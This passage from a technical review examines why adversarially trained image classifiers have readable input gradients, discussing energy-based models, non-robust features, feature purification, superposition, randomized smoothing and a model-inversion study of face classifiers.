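The constant $Z$ makes the probabilities of all possible images and labels add up to one. We can't compute it for images of realistic size, so the density is *unnormalised*. But because $Z$ is the same for every image and label, it drops out of the gradients. It also cancels when we divide $p(x,y)$ by $p(x)$, which gives back the softmax formula. In an *energy-based model*, low energy means high probability. Here the energy is $E(x,y)=-f_y(x)$ for an image with a label and $E(x)=-\log\sum_y\exp f_y(x)$ for an image alone.

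Taking logarithms and then gradients splits the gradient of a logit into two parts:

$$\nabla f_y(x)=\nabla\log p(y\mid x)+\nabla\log p(x)$$

The term $\nabla\log p(y\mid x)$, which is the loss gradient with its sign reversed, describes the decision. $\nabla\log p(x)$ describes which changes would make the image more probable under the network's implicit density, whatever its class. Adding $g$ changes only the second term. In the two-pixel example, the altered gradient $(1,10)$ is the sum of a decision part $(0.24,0)$ and a density part $(0.76,10)$. Adding $g$ makes the image $(1,1)$ about 22,000 times as probable as $(1,0)$, but the classifier still gives both the same label with the same confidence.

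Ordinary classification training never uses $p(x)$, and its loss gives no reward for rating photographs as more probable than static. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore hypothesised that logit gradients look structured when the implicit density of each class happens to match the real distribution of its images. They tested this with *score matching*, which trains a model to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\operatorname{tr}\big(\nabla^2\log p(x)\big)+\tfrac12\lVert\nabla\log p(x)\rVert^2\right]$$

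Up to a constant, this measures the mismatch between the model's score and the true score, so one can minimise it without knowing the true density. The trace $\operatorname{tr}$ adds up the curvature of the log-density along each pixel, and a negative value puts the training images near peaks of the density. The other term is a gradient penalty like the one in the previous section. Srinivas and Fleuret applied the objective to class densities, replacing $\nabla\log p$ with $\nabla f_i$.

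Researchers trained four versions of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. One version used "anti-score-matching", which rewards positive curvature up to a threshold and so makes the model's implicit density worse. To see what each model's density contained, they started from random inputs, changed them to raise one class's logit, and used a separately trained classifier to label the results.

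| Training | Accuracy on photographs | Generated images labelled as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.01% | 59.47% |
| Score matching | 72.20% | 72.75% |
| Anti-score-matching | 74.87% | 16.40% |
| Gradient penalty only | 76.60% | 80.07% |

The ordinary network's density was higher for noisy copies of photographs than for the photographs themselves. Score matching and the gradient penalty both improved this and made the logit gradients look more like the object. Anti-score-matching gave the noisiest gradients.

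In another test, Srinivas and Fleuret replaced the pixels that a gradient ranked as least important with the image's mean value and measured the loss of accuracy. Gradients from the score-matched and penalised networks were better than the ordinary network's own gradients at finding pixels it did not need. This would be surprising if a gradient mainly described the decisions of its own network. But all the networks learned from the same photographs and may rely on many of the same pixels, so the test cannot distinguish what they all learned about the data from what they all base their decisions on.

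The experiments support the hypothesis only in part. Each form of training changed the accuracy as well as the density, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of $g$. The gradient penalty gave the most recognisable images although it does not explicitly fit a density. Srinivas and Fleuret call this surprising and do not explain it. Score matching was also sensitive to its settings, and seven of the 20 combinations tested gave less recognisable images than the ordinary network did. Srinivas and Fleuret did not test an adversarially trained model and only conjectured that adversarial training has similar effects.

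They advise against using logit gradients to interpret a classifier. For those who must use them, they recommend a score-matched or gradient-penalised model, because its gradients estimate the gradient of the data distribution more reliably. On this view, the gradients of such a model describe the data better but do not necessarily explain the classifier better.

### How adversarial training resembles density training

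Grathwohl and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier to model the density $p(x)$. Their method, JEM (Joint Energy-based Model), combines the usual classification loss with a procedure that improves this density model. The procedure starts from noise or a saved earlier sample and takes 20 steps that lower the energy, adding a little random noise each time. It then changes the weights to raise the energy of the resulting image and lower that of real photographs. If the generated images had the same distribution as the photographs, the two changes would cancel on average.

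On CIFAR-10, JEM classified 92.9% of images correctly, compared with 95.8% for a similar network trained only to classify, and it generated recognisable pictures of all ten classes. Grathwohl and colleagues also started from noise and changed the image until each model gave "car" a probability above 0.9. The ordinary classifier's images were still unstructured noise. Images from an adversarially trained classifier had some structure but looked unrealistic, and JEM's showed parts of a car.

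This comparison of a few pictures is relevant to the logit-shift argument because the search raised a class probability, which $g$ cannot affect. A network could in theory learn a perfect density without changing its decision gradients, but in JEM, learning the density seems to have changed them, probably because the same weights produce both.

Grathwohl and colleagues note that adversarial training follows a similar routine. In both methods, the trainer follows a gradient to create an image that strongly affects some output of the network, then changes the weights to reduce that effect. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers*, develop the comparison by writing the classification loss as a difference between two energies:

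$$L(x,y)=E(x,y)-E(x)$$

An attack that raises this loss tends to raise $E(x,y)$, so adversarial examples are high-energy points close to real images, and training on them lowers their energy. JEM does the opposite: it finds low-energy points and raises their energy. Zhu and colleagues argue that both methods leave a flat region of low energy around the data, so a search that starts from noise and moves towards lower energy arrives at something like a real image. In a standard network, the low-energy region lies away from real images, and the same search produces a poor image.

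They tracked both energies through 50 epochs (passes over the training set) of adversarial training on CIFAR-10. The attacks consistently raised $E(x,y)$ and the weight updates lowered it again, while the change in $E(x)$ fluctuated around zero. The images they generated improved when they dropped $E(x)$ and followed $E(x,y)$ alone.

They also trained ordinary classifiers on images with random noise added, expecting the noise to find high-energy points less efficiently than an attack. Classifiers trained with weak noise produced barely recognisable pictures. When the noise was three times as strong, people could make out cars, birds and ships in the pictures, although the classifiers' accuracy on clean images was almost the same.

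This account is weak because the adversarial objective does not determine $E(x,y)$. Subtracting any function $g(x)$ from both energies leaves their difference, and therefore the worst-case loss, unchanged, so the objective does not require low energy near photographs. Zhu and colleagues found that this energy falls in practice and call the fall a by-product of adversarial training, but the reason must lie in the architecture or the training process.

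Their measurements of density quality are also hard to interpret. They used the score-matching objective itself, on which lower is better. For the joint density of images and labels, it was 6.97 for a standard network, 2.83 for an adversarially trained one and 0.330 for JEM. But a flat energy function, which contains no information about images, would score zero and beat all three. The fall from 6.97 to 2.83 therefore doesn't settle the dispute over whether the adversarially trained network has learned more about photographs or its outputs have only become smoother.

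The quality of generated pictures is better evidence. JEM's CIFAR-10 pictures had a Fréchet Inception Distance of 38.40, compared with 60.90 for the adversarially trained classifier (lower is better). But when Zhu and colleagues attacked the public JEM model with L-infinity perturbations of up to 8/255, its accuracy was only 6.11%. So a model can generate better pictures than a robust classifier while having little robustness itself. *Implicit Generation and Generalization in Energy-Based Models* (2019) reports an energy-based model that is robust without adversarial training, but that model classifies only 49.6% of clean images correctly.

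Later work has tried to combine the two kinds of training. Zhu and colleagues' method attacks $E(x,y)$ directly and also trains the density. It generates pictures about as good as JEM's and raises robust accuracy to 30.55%, with 85.16% accuracy on clean images. *Your Classifier Can Do More* (2025), which aims to balance classification, robustness and generation, describes adversarial samples as improbable inputs that an energy-based model should give high energy. Adversarial training instead lowers their energy. The resemblance between the two kinds of training is therefore limited, because a precise model of the data would distinguish a photograph from its attacked copy, while adversarial training teaches the network to treat them alike.

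### Reconstructing faces from a classifier

In a *model inversion attack*, someone with access to a trained classifier tries to reconstruct what its private training images looked like. The attack is another way to separate general knowledge of images from knowledge of a class. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* applies it to classifiers that identify celebrities in two collections of photographs, FaceScrub and CelebA. The study compares 13 ways of training the classifier, including ordinary training, adversarial training at two strengths, eight defences against model inversion, and one method that deliberately makes the classifier non-robust.

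The attacker uses a face generator trained on faces of people who are not in the private photographs. Starting from a random face, the attacker adjusts the generator's internal code over 50 steps so that the classifier assigns the face to a chosen person. A separate classifier, the evaluator, then classifies the result to test whether it looks like that person. The study scored the same reconstructions with a standard evaluator and an adversarially trained one. It also measured their distance from the private photographs in the representation of FaceNet, a face-recognition network.

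For ResNet-152 classifiers trained on FaceScrub, the usual form of the attack gave these results:

| Training of the attacked classifier | Accuracy on photographs | Success, standard evaluator | Success, robust evaluator | Distance to private photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.3% | 82.3% | 46.3% | 0.806 |
| Adversarial, budget 0.01 | 92.8% | 67.6% | 93.4% | 0.758 |
| Adversarial, budget 0.031 | 89.1% | 43.0% | 90.1% | 0.849 |
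| Deliberately non-robust | 94.1% | 5.8% | 4.2% | 1.225 |

The study concludes that robust models leak more recognisable reconstructions, and that the standard evaluator misses visible facial structure. However, the ranking of ordinary and robust classifiers depends on the evaluator. Reconstructions score better when the classifier and the evaluator were trained the same way, and under FaceNet the ordinary classifier ranks between the two robust ones. The study had no human raters, so it doesn't show which reconstructions people would recognise.

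The deliberately non-robust classifier provides clearer evidence. It identifies people in photographs almost as accurately as the ordinary one, yet the attack recovers almost nothing from it by either evaluator's measure. On FaceScrub, changing the attack's loss and multiplying its learning rate by ten did not help against this classifier, although the same changes raised success against the ordinary one to 96.9% on the standard evaluator. Classifiers with similar accuracy can therefore differ greatly in how much recognisable content an attacker can extract.

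The study also predicted the attack's success from a classifier's clean accuracy and its robustness to very small perturbations. It fitted the relationship on 16 models and tested it on 32 others. The predictions had a pseudo-R² (where 1 is a perfect fit) of 0.740 with stronger attacks and the robust evaluator, compared with 0.598 with the usual attack and evaluator.

Every reconstruction looks like a face because the generator can produce little else. The likeness to a particular private person has to come from the classifier, since the generator was not trained on images of that person. The modified attacks use losses that depend only on class probabilities, which do not change when $g$ is added to the logits. The likeness therefore comes from the decision part of the gradient, which distinguishes one person from another. In the face experiment, the general knowledge of images that $p(x)$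 represents comes from the generator, a model separate from the classifier.

The visible structure of the gradients poorly predicted how much the attacker could recover. The study measured how closely the gradients aligned with directions the generator could follow, on a scale from 0 to 1. On FaceScrub with ResNet-152, this alignment was 0.144 for the ordinary classifier and about 0.4 for the two robust ones. Across the 32 test models, however, it predicted the attack's success with a pseudo-R² of only 0.085. One privacy defence, Trap-MID, produced sparse gradients that looked little like a face, yet a modified attack succeeded 87.3% of the time, as measured by the standard evaluator.

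### Whether a class density is semantic knowledge

A defender of readable gradients can reply that knowing what a class looks like is semantic knowledge. A network whose class densities make stripes more probable for "zebra" than for "horse" has learned something about zebras. By Bayes' rule, accurate class densities and the frequency of each class are also enough for the best possible classification.

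The reply works best for the difference between two logits. If the classes are equally common,

$$\nabla f_A-\nabla f_B=\nabla\log p(x\mid A)-\nabla\log p(x\mid B)$$

The added function $g$ cancels on the left, so this gradient describes the classifier's choice between A and B. The right side describes how the implicit densities of the two classes differ. This part of the gradient therefore describes both the decision and the data as the network implicitly models it. If following it turns an image of a horse into one of a zebra, the network associates the added stripes with zebras, and the stripes also raise the probability that it chooses "zebra" over "horse".

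The gradient of a single logit also contains everything that the classes share. A network might have learned how a zebra's legs look without using them to tell zebras from horses, and the legs could still appear in the gradient. The reply therefore does not show that a readable logit gradient is faithful. It also has no bearing on whether the model responds as people do. The claim that the gradient is readable does not depend on the reply, because a good density would explain why people recognise the object.

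The reply supports only a weaker form of the claim that the features are semantic. The gradient may show that the network has learned something about a class, but that something may not be part of the object, such as the blue sky behind the horses. A density may also capture textures and colours without capturing how the parts of an animal fit together. Srinivas and Fleuret do not describe any of their generated images as realistic, although a separate network assigned 80% of those from the gradient-penalised model to the intended class. The images evidently contain patterns specific to each class, but the separate network's labels cannot show whether those patterns are objects or only textures.

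## What adversarial training changes in the features a network uses

Adversarial training may make a network's gradients readable by teaching the network something new, or only by removing something that made the gradients look like noise. To find out which, researchers have changed the training images and examined the representations inside trained networks.

### Useful and robustly useful features

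Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry the image is. They consider two classes with labels $y=-1$ and $y=+1$, and rescale each feature to have mean zero and variance one. A feature is *ρ-useful*, for some $\rho>0$, if it correlates with the label:

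$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,y\cdot f(x)\,]\ge\rho$$

It is *γ-robustly useful*, for some $\gamma>0$, if the correlation survives the worst perturbation in the allowed set $\Delta$:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta}\, y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma$$

A *useful, non-robust feature* predicts the label on clean images, but an attacker can reverse the correlation.

In the earlier two-pixel example, the second pixel never varied, so it was useless for classification. Suppose instead that it predicts the label well, though its average differs only slightly between the classes. The first pixel averages 1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The second averages 0.2 and −0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the two vary independently. The sign of the first pixel gives the right class 84% of the time, and the sign of the second does so 98% of the time. The best classifier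 gives the pixels weights of 1 and 20 and is right 98.7% of the time. An attacker who can change the input by up to 0.5 in L2 norm can move the second pixel from 0.2 to −0.3, which reduces the classifier's accuracy to about 1%.

Ilyas and colleagues analyse data of this kind, with two bell-shaped (Gaussian) classes. They prove that, for small budgets and in a slightly simplified version of the problem, robust training learns the correct class averages but replaces the true covariance $\Sigma$ with

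$$\Sigma_r=\tfrac12\Sigma+\tfrac1\lambda I+\sqrt{\tfrac1\lambda\Sigma+\tfrac14\Sigma^2}$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\lambda$ gets smaller as the budget grows. The formula sets the classifier's weights as if every direction were noisier than it is, which has the largest effect in directions where the data vary least. With $\lambda=10$, the weights in the example become about 0.84 and 1.46. Accuracy on clean images falls to 91%, and accuracy under the same attack rises to 63%.

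The gradient also turns towards the line between the two class averages, and the cosine of the angle between them rises from 0.24 to 0.66. The new gradient would be easier to read because it looks more like the difference between typical members of the two classes, but the classifier achieves this by relying less on its better predictor. Ilyas and colleagues prove a general form of this alignment, but their result compares only the worst cases over all possible class averages, so it does not guarantee better alignment in every problem.

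### The robust and the mislabelled training sets

To test whether real photographs contain useful, non-robust features, Ilyas and colleagues built new training sets from CIFAR-10. For the *robust dataset*, they ran the same search as Engstrom and colleagues, altering a randomly chosen training image until its representation in a robust network nearly matched that of another training image $x$. They gave the altered image the label of $x$. Because the starting image was chosen independently of that label, the features that predict the label in the altered image should mainly be ones the robust network uses. As a control, they built a second dataset the same way using a standard network.

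They then trained new networks on these images without any adversarial training and tested them on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at L2 budget 0.25 | Accuracy at L2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, robust dataset | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
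| Ordinary, control dataset | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

The network trained on the robust dataset resists some attacks even though it was trained without any, so its robustness must come from the images. It is still much less robust than the network used to build the dataset, partly because the altered images differ from real photographs. On held-out images altered in the same way, its accuracy at an attack budget of 0.25 is 62.49%.

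In the second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues chose a wrong class $t$ for each training image, added a perturbation with an L2 norm of at most 0.5 that made a standard network predict $t$, and relabelled the image as $t$. A picture of a dog might look unchanged but be labelled "cat". In one version they chose $t$ at random, and in the other they always used the class after the original one on the list.

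A person who learned from these images would learn nothing useful from the random set and systematically wrong labels from the shifted set. But new networks trained on the random set classified ordinary, correctly labelled CIFAR-10 test photographs with 63.3% accuracy, and those trained on the shifted set reached 43.7%. Guessing would give 10%. On Restricted ImageNet, which has nine classes, the accuracies were 87.9% and 64.4%.

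The shifted version gives stronger evidence. An attack may add a trace of visible, robust features of the target class, which could help a network trained on the random version. In the shifted version, the visible content of every "cat" image comes from a different class, so a network that relied on it would misclassify real photographs. This happened when Ilyas and colleagues used a robust network to make the perturbations. A network trained on the resulting images classified only 5.8% of photographs correctly, but its answers matched the shifted labels 65.5% of the time.

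### Readability from discarded information

These results suggest that standard networks use patterns that predict the label but people cannot see. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) suggests that people may miss these patterns because human vision lacks the acuity, or because people cannot grasp fine patterns spread across a whole image.

If standard networks do rely on such patterns, a gradient that looks like noise may accurately show what the network uses. Ilyas and colleagues warn that methods which make explanations of standard networks look cleaner can hide predictive features, and that no explanation of such a network can be both readable and faithful. Adversarial training changes the network so that an explanation can be both. The readable features of a robust model are then poor evidence of what a standard model has learned from the same photographs,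 because the standard model also uses features that the robust one does not.

The same account explains why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another. Networks trained on similar data should learn similar non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the shifted dataset and found that those that learned most from it were also fooled most often by the original network's adversarial examples.

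### Objections to non-robust features

The online journal *Distill* published a discussion of these claims in 2019. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that fool one network but not others, and showed that a network trained on them does not learn to classify photographs. Some adversarial examples are therefore just faults of a particular model. Ilyas and colleagues accept this and claim only that useful non-robust features are one cause of vulnerability.

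Gabriel Goh objected that the definition of a useful, non-robust feature includes some features whose useful part is visible to people. For example, adding a useful, robust feature such as "has whiskers" to a meaningless pattern that an attacker can easily change produces a feature that predicts the label but is not robust. Ilyas and colleagues agree that their definition allows this. They reply that attacks on such a feature would change only the meaningless part, so networks trained on the mislabelled images would not have learned to classify real photographs. Goh also measured how much the visible traces of the target class contribute in the random version, and found a small effect.

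*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) questions whether a feature should count as useful if it helps with only one kind of training. The team built robust and non-robust datasets by matching activations, as Ilyas and colleagues had done, and trained networks on them by three methods that need no labels. Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar representations to differently cropped and recoloured copies of an image, masked image modelling trains it to fill in hidden patches, and the third method trains a diffusion model. Li and colleagues then trained a linear classifier on each network's representations and divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same method reached with the original images.

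On CIFAR-10 with contrastive learning, this ratio was 0.791 for the robust dataset and 0.433 for the non-robust one. The non-robust dataset's lowest ratio for any method on CIFAR-10 was 0.307. On Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, the non-robust dataset's ratio was 0.645 with ordinary labelled training but 0.141 with a diffusion model. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of learning. Adversarial examples also transferred well between architectures trained with labels but poorly between training methods.

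However, a faint pattern can predict a label very well and still be useless for filling in a missing patch. The non-robust images visibly resemble the unrelated photographs they started from, so a network that learns without labels can do its task by representing that visible content and ignoring the rest. The experiment does not refute the claim that non-robust features predict labels, but it shows that robust features are useful for several tasks, which is some evidence that they describe what is in the picture.

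Li and colleagues also tested the robust dataset with AutoAttack, a stronger set of attacks. At an L2 budget of 0.5, a network trained on the dataset with labels kept 18.93% accuracy, not far below the 21.85% that Ilyas and colleagues reported. But the networks trained on robust images without labels had almost no robustness, and the worst kept 0.23% accuracy under an L-infinity budget of 4/255. Robustness therefore depends on how the network learns as well as on the images, so it is hard to treat "robust features" as a property of the images alone.

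### Feature purification

*Feature Purification* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2020) argues that adversarial training mostly keeps the features of a standard network and cleans a small part of each one. The experiments with altered datasets instead treat a feature as something a network either uses or drops.

They prove this for artificial data in which every input is a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary:

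$$x=\mathbf{M}z+\xi$$

The columns of $\mathbf{M}$ are $d$ orthogonal patterns, each entry of $z$ is the strength of one pattern, and $\xi$ is noise. Only about $k$ of the $d$ entries of $z$ are nonzero, with $k$ much smaller than $d$. The label is the sign of a weighted sum of these entries, $\langle w^\star,z\rangle$. The network has two layers and uses ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise.

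For this data, Allen-Zhu and Li prove that ordinary training gives nearly perfect accuracy on clean inputs and almost zero accuracy under small attacks, even with unlimited training data. The weights of many hidden units consist of one dictionary pattern plus a *dense mixture*, which contains a tiny amount of nearly every other pattern. The mixture builds up because each training step adds whatever correlates with the label on average.

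The mixture matters only under attack. Suppose there are 10,000 patterns, an input contains 25 of them at strengths of ±0.2, and the mixture contains 0.002 of every pattern. Each of the 25 contributes ±0.0004 to the mixture's response, and these contributions mostly cancel, leaving about 0.002. An attacker with an L2 budget of 0.2 can change all 10,000 patterns by 0.002 each, choosing the signs so that the effects add up. The response is then 0.04, 20 times the usual value.

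The mixture would also distort the input gradient. In a two-layer network with equal output weights, the gradient is the sum of the active units' weight vectors. If the mixture points the same way in every unit, its contributions from 100 active units add up to 100 times its length in one unit, while 100 main patterns at right angles to each other add up to only ten times the length of one. A mixture that is barely visible in any single unit can therefore dominate the gradient.

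Adversarial training with a simple one-step attack, applied to the ordinarily trained network, removes the mixtures. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that the resulting network has nearly perfect accuracy against every perturbation of the same size, and that no linear classifier can achieve this on the same data. Their proof fixes the output weights and raises the units' thresholds by hand. It also starts adversarial training from a trained network, whereas practitioners usually start from random weights.

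In experiments on CIFAR-10, Allen-Zhu and Li compared the weights of AlexNet and ResNet-34 before and after adversarial training. For most units, the two sets of weights had a cosine similarity of around 0.8 or more, although they had little in common with the random starting weights. In ResNet-34, this modest change raised robust accuracy from zero to above 42%. This suggests that much of what people recognise in a robust network was already in the standard one.

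This account is closer to that of Ilyas and colleagues than it seems, because the attack in the proof uses what they would call a useful, non-robust feature. The attack moves the input along $\mathbf{M}w^\star$, which is also the weight vector of a linear classifier that labels the noise-free data perfectly. The network stores this direction in small amounts across many units.

### Superposition in toy models

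In *superposition*, a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features interfere with one another. Suppose a single unit stores both "whiskers" and "wheels", with strengths $a_1$ and $a_2$. It can hold $h=a_1-a_2$, and the next layer can read a positive value as whiskers and a negative one as wheels. This works as long as photographs rarely contain both. If a cat's whiskers have strength 1 and an attacker adds a faint wheel pattern of strength 0.6, the unit's value falls to 0.4. The network now detects weaker whiskers, although the whiskers in the image are unchanged.

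With more dimensions, each feature $i$ has a direction $\mathbf{v}_i$ of length one, and the network reads feature $j$ as

$$\mathbf{v}_j\cdot\mathbf{h}=a_j+\sum_{i\ne j}a_i\,(\mathbf{v}_j\cdot\mathbf{v}_i)$$

If 100 other features each overlap with feature $j$ by 0.1, raising each of them by 0.05 adds 0.5 of interference to the reading of $j$. If the features correspond to separate directions in the input, the L2 norm of this change is also 0.5, so the attack works as well as changing feature $j$ directly. A hundred faint, unrelated patterns look like noise. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) use this mechanism to explain why adversarial perturbations look the way they do and why robust networks are more readable.

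Researchers tested whether superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, makes networks more vulnerable to adversarial attacks. They used toy networks that compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. Such a network stores more features when each one is rarely active. Across 30 networks, vulnerability increased with superposition, apart from a dip where features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions. Adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension, and in one comparison the standard network's features interfered with each other about twice as much as the robust network's.

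Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, trained small linear networks to classify artificial data through a layer with fewer dimensions than there were classes. They calculated the best attack from the overlaps between class directions and compared it with the attacks that PGD found. The cosine between the two was 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. This agreement is not very surprising, because in a linear network the calculated attack is the gradient of the difference between two class scores, and PGD follows gradients. The more informative result is that the share of attacks that transferred between networks rose from 5% to 98% as the networks' arrangements of features became more alike.

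In the single-author preprint *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) proposes that robust networks have less superposition because they drop non-robust features. In data with 30 strong and 70 weak features, adversarially trained toy networks dropped exactly the 70 weak ones. The design nearly guarantees this outcome, because a weak feature is never larger than 0.2, while the attack budget, set at 10% of the average input's length, is roughly 1. The network also has to reconstruct its inputs, and dropping features that small adds very little reconstruction error. Elimadi excluded sparsity levels at which the effect does not appear, and the experiment does not test whether the weak features would help classify anything.

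### Superposition in image networks

Nobody can yet set the amount of superposition in a full-sized image network, or measure it directly. Gorton and Lewis estimated it with *sparse autoencoders*, networks trained to rebuild a layer's activations from a few active features out of a large learned set. More superposition should make the activations harder to rebuild. Gorton and Lewis used ResNet18 networks trained on ImageNet with L2 budgets of 0, 1, 3 and 5, and found that the autoencoders rebuilt the activations of the more robust networks more accurately. A robust network may retain less detail about each image, which would make its activations easier to rebuild whether or not its features overlap less, but Gorton and Lewis could think of no explanation other than reduced superposition.

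Stevinson and colleagues studied a setting closer to real networks by inserting a narrow layer before the output of vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and two other image datasets, successful attacks had the structure predicted from the overlaps between class directions. They describe superposition as sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability.

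Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that adversarial training does not always reduce superposition. They measured each feature's share $p_i$ of the total activation in a sparse autoencoder and calculated the number of *effective features*:

$$F=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\log p_i\Big)$$

If four features have equal shares, $F$ is 4. If one has 97% and the other three have 1% each, $F$ is about 1.2. Dividing $F$ by the number of units in the layer gives a measure of superposition. In toy models, where the true amount of superposition is known, this measure had a correlation of 0.94 with it.

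Bereska and colleagues found that adversarial training increased the number of effective features while making the network more robust when the task was simple and the network had spare capacity, but reduced the number when the task was harder or the network was smaller. The pattern appeared in several architectures, including ResNet-18, on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and CIFAR-10. A network can therefore become more robust without reducing superposition, which contradicts the simple claim that superposition causes vulnerability.

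The finding need not contradict the measurements by Gorton and Lewis. ImageNet has 1,000 classes and the final representation of a ResNet-18 has 512 dimensions, so the task is hard for that network and we would expect a reduction. But superposition cannot be the general reason for readable features if robust networks on easier tasks also have them. A better test would compare how readable the gradients are in equally robust networks with different amounts of superposition.

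### Texture, shape and spatial frequency

According to several of these accounts, adversarial training removes faint, fine-grained patterns, so a robust network should rely less on texture and more on outlines. Zhang and Zhu (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested this with altered photographs. They damaged texture by repainting the photographs in another style or pushing pixel values towards the extremes. They also cut the photographs into square patches and shuffled them, which destroys the overall shape but keeps the texture within each patch. They concluded that adversarial training makes networks depend less on texture and more on shape.

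A network that relies mainly on low *spatial frequencies*, the coarse variations in brightness and colour that survive blurring, could produce the same results. Repainting a photograph changes its fine detail more than its coarse layout, while shuffling patches scrambles the layout. A network given only blurred images would therefore appear to rely on shape in both tests, even if it did not represent objects' outlines.

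Robust training can also be expected to favor low spatial frequencies. Natural images vary much less at high frequencies, and by Ilyas and colleagues' formula, robust training most reduces a classifier's reliance on the directions in which the data vary least. Allen-Zhu and Li mention earlier theories that adversarial training prevents a network from learning high-frequency signals, and none of these explanations requires the network to have a concept of an object.

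Images that separate shape from spatial frequency would make a better test. A thin line drawing shows an object's shape mostly through fine detail, so a network that had learned shapes should recognise it, while one limited to coarse patterns should do poorly. Conversely, a zebra's stripes are a texture but are broad enough to survive blurring. Such stripes appeared when Santurkar and colleagues used a robust classifier to turn images of horses into images of zebras.

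## Getting readable gradients by other means

Adversarial training changes several things at once, including the images a network learns from, the size of its gradients and its resistance to attack. To find out which of these makes gradients readable, researchers have built robust networks without attacks and obtained recognisable pictures from networks with little robustness. They have also trained networks to have readable gradients and then measured their robustness.

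### Robustness without adversarial training

*Randomized smoothing* makes a classifier robust by averaging its outputs over many noisy copies of an image. If $f$ is the original network and $u$ is random noise, the smoothed network is

$$\hat f_\sigma(x)=\mathbb{E}_{u\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)}\,[\,f(x+u)\,]$$

A small change to the image barely changes the range of noisy copies, so the average changes slowly. This makes it possible to calculate an L2 distance within which the predicted class is guaranteed, with high probability, to stay the same.

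Kaur and colleagues found that smoothed networks also have perceptually aligned gradients. They trained a ResNet-50 on noisy ImageNet photographs, then moved images towards a chosen class, averaging the gradient over 20 noisy copies at each step. Within an L2 distance of 40 from the originals, the images took on features of the chosen class, as they do with an adversarially trained network. Weak noise scattered parts of the object across the image, while strong noise tended to produce a single object. Many images still lacked overall coherence, and one showed a solar dish made of several overlapping dishes.

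This evidence is pictures that the researchers judged by eye. Kaur and colleagues also got better pictures by raising the class's logit than by lowering the loss. By the logit-shift argument, the extra quality may come from content that has no effect on the network's decisions.

Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, tested the gradient penalty on a large scale. For L-infinity attacks, the earlier derivation gives a penalty on the L1 norm of the loss gradient. They applied this penalty to a Swin Transformer, a type of vision transformer, while training it only on unattacked ImageNet photographs. They tested the results with AutoAttack and measured how closely the size of the gradient at each pixel followed the edges in the photograph:

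| Training | Clean accuracy | Budget 1/255 | Budget 2/255 | Budget 4/255 | Correlation with edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0% | 0% | 0% | −0.44 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% | +0.57 |
| Adversarial | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% | +0.57 |

The ordinary network's gradient is largest in flat regions of the photograph, while both robust networks' gradients follow the edges and look alike. The penalty reaches about 92% of adversarial training's robust accuracy at the largest budget and takes about 63% of the computing time. The gap between the two methods grows with the budget, as expected from a formula that is exact only for very small changes. However, the adversarially trained network used a budget of 4/255 in training, and Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues note that a smaller one might have widened the gap at small budgets.

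Earlier attempts to use gradient penalties on ImageNet gave poor results, which Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues attribute largely to ReLU units. The slope of a ReLU jumps at zero, which makes a penalty on slopes hard to minimise. A ResNet-50 trained with the penalty reached 6.82% robust accuracy using ReLU units and 30.00% using GeLU units, which are smooth. Under adversarial training, switching from ReLU to GeLU raised robust accuracy by only about one point.

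A third route limits the slope of the network everywhere. A function is *1-Lipschitz* if its output never changes by more than the distance between two inputs:

$$|f(x)-f(z)|\le\lVert x-z\rVert$$

If the sign of $f(x)$ decides between two classes, an attacker has to move the image by at least $|f(x)|$ to change the answer. Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues (2022), in *On the explainable properties of 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks*, built networks whose layers all obey this limit and trained them with the loss

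$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\nu}[f(x)]-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu}[f(x)]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\;m-y f(x))\big]$$

Here $\mu$ and $\nu$ are the distributions of images with labels $y=+1$ and $y=-1$. The first two terms push the outputs for the two classes as far apart as the slope limit allows. The last term penalises misclassified images and images whose output is within a margin $m$ of zero.

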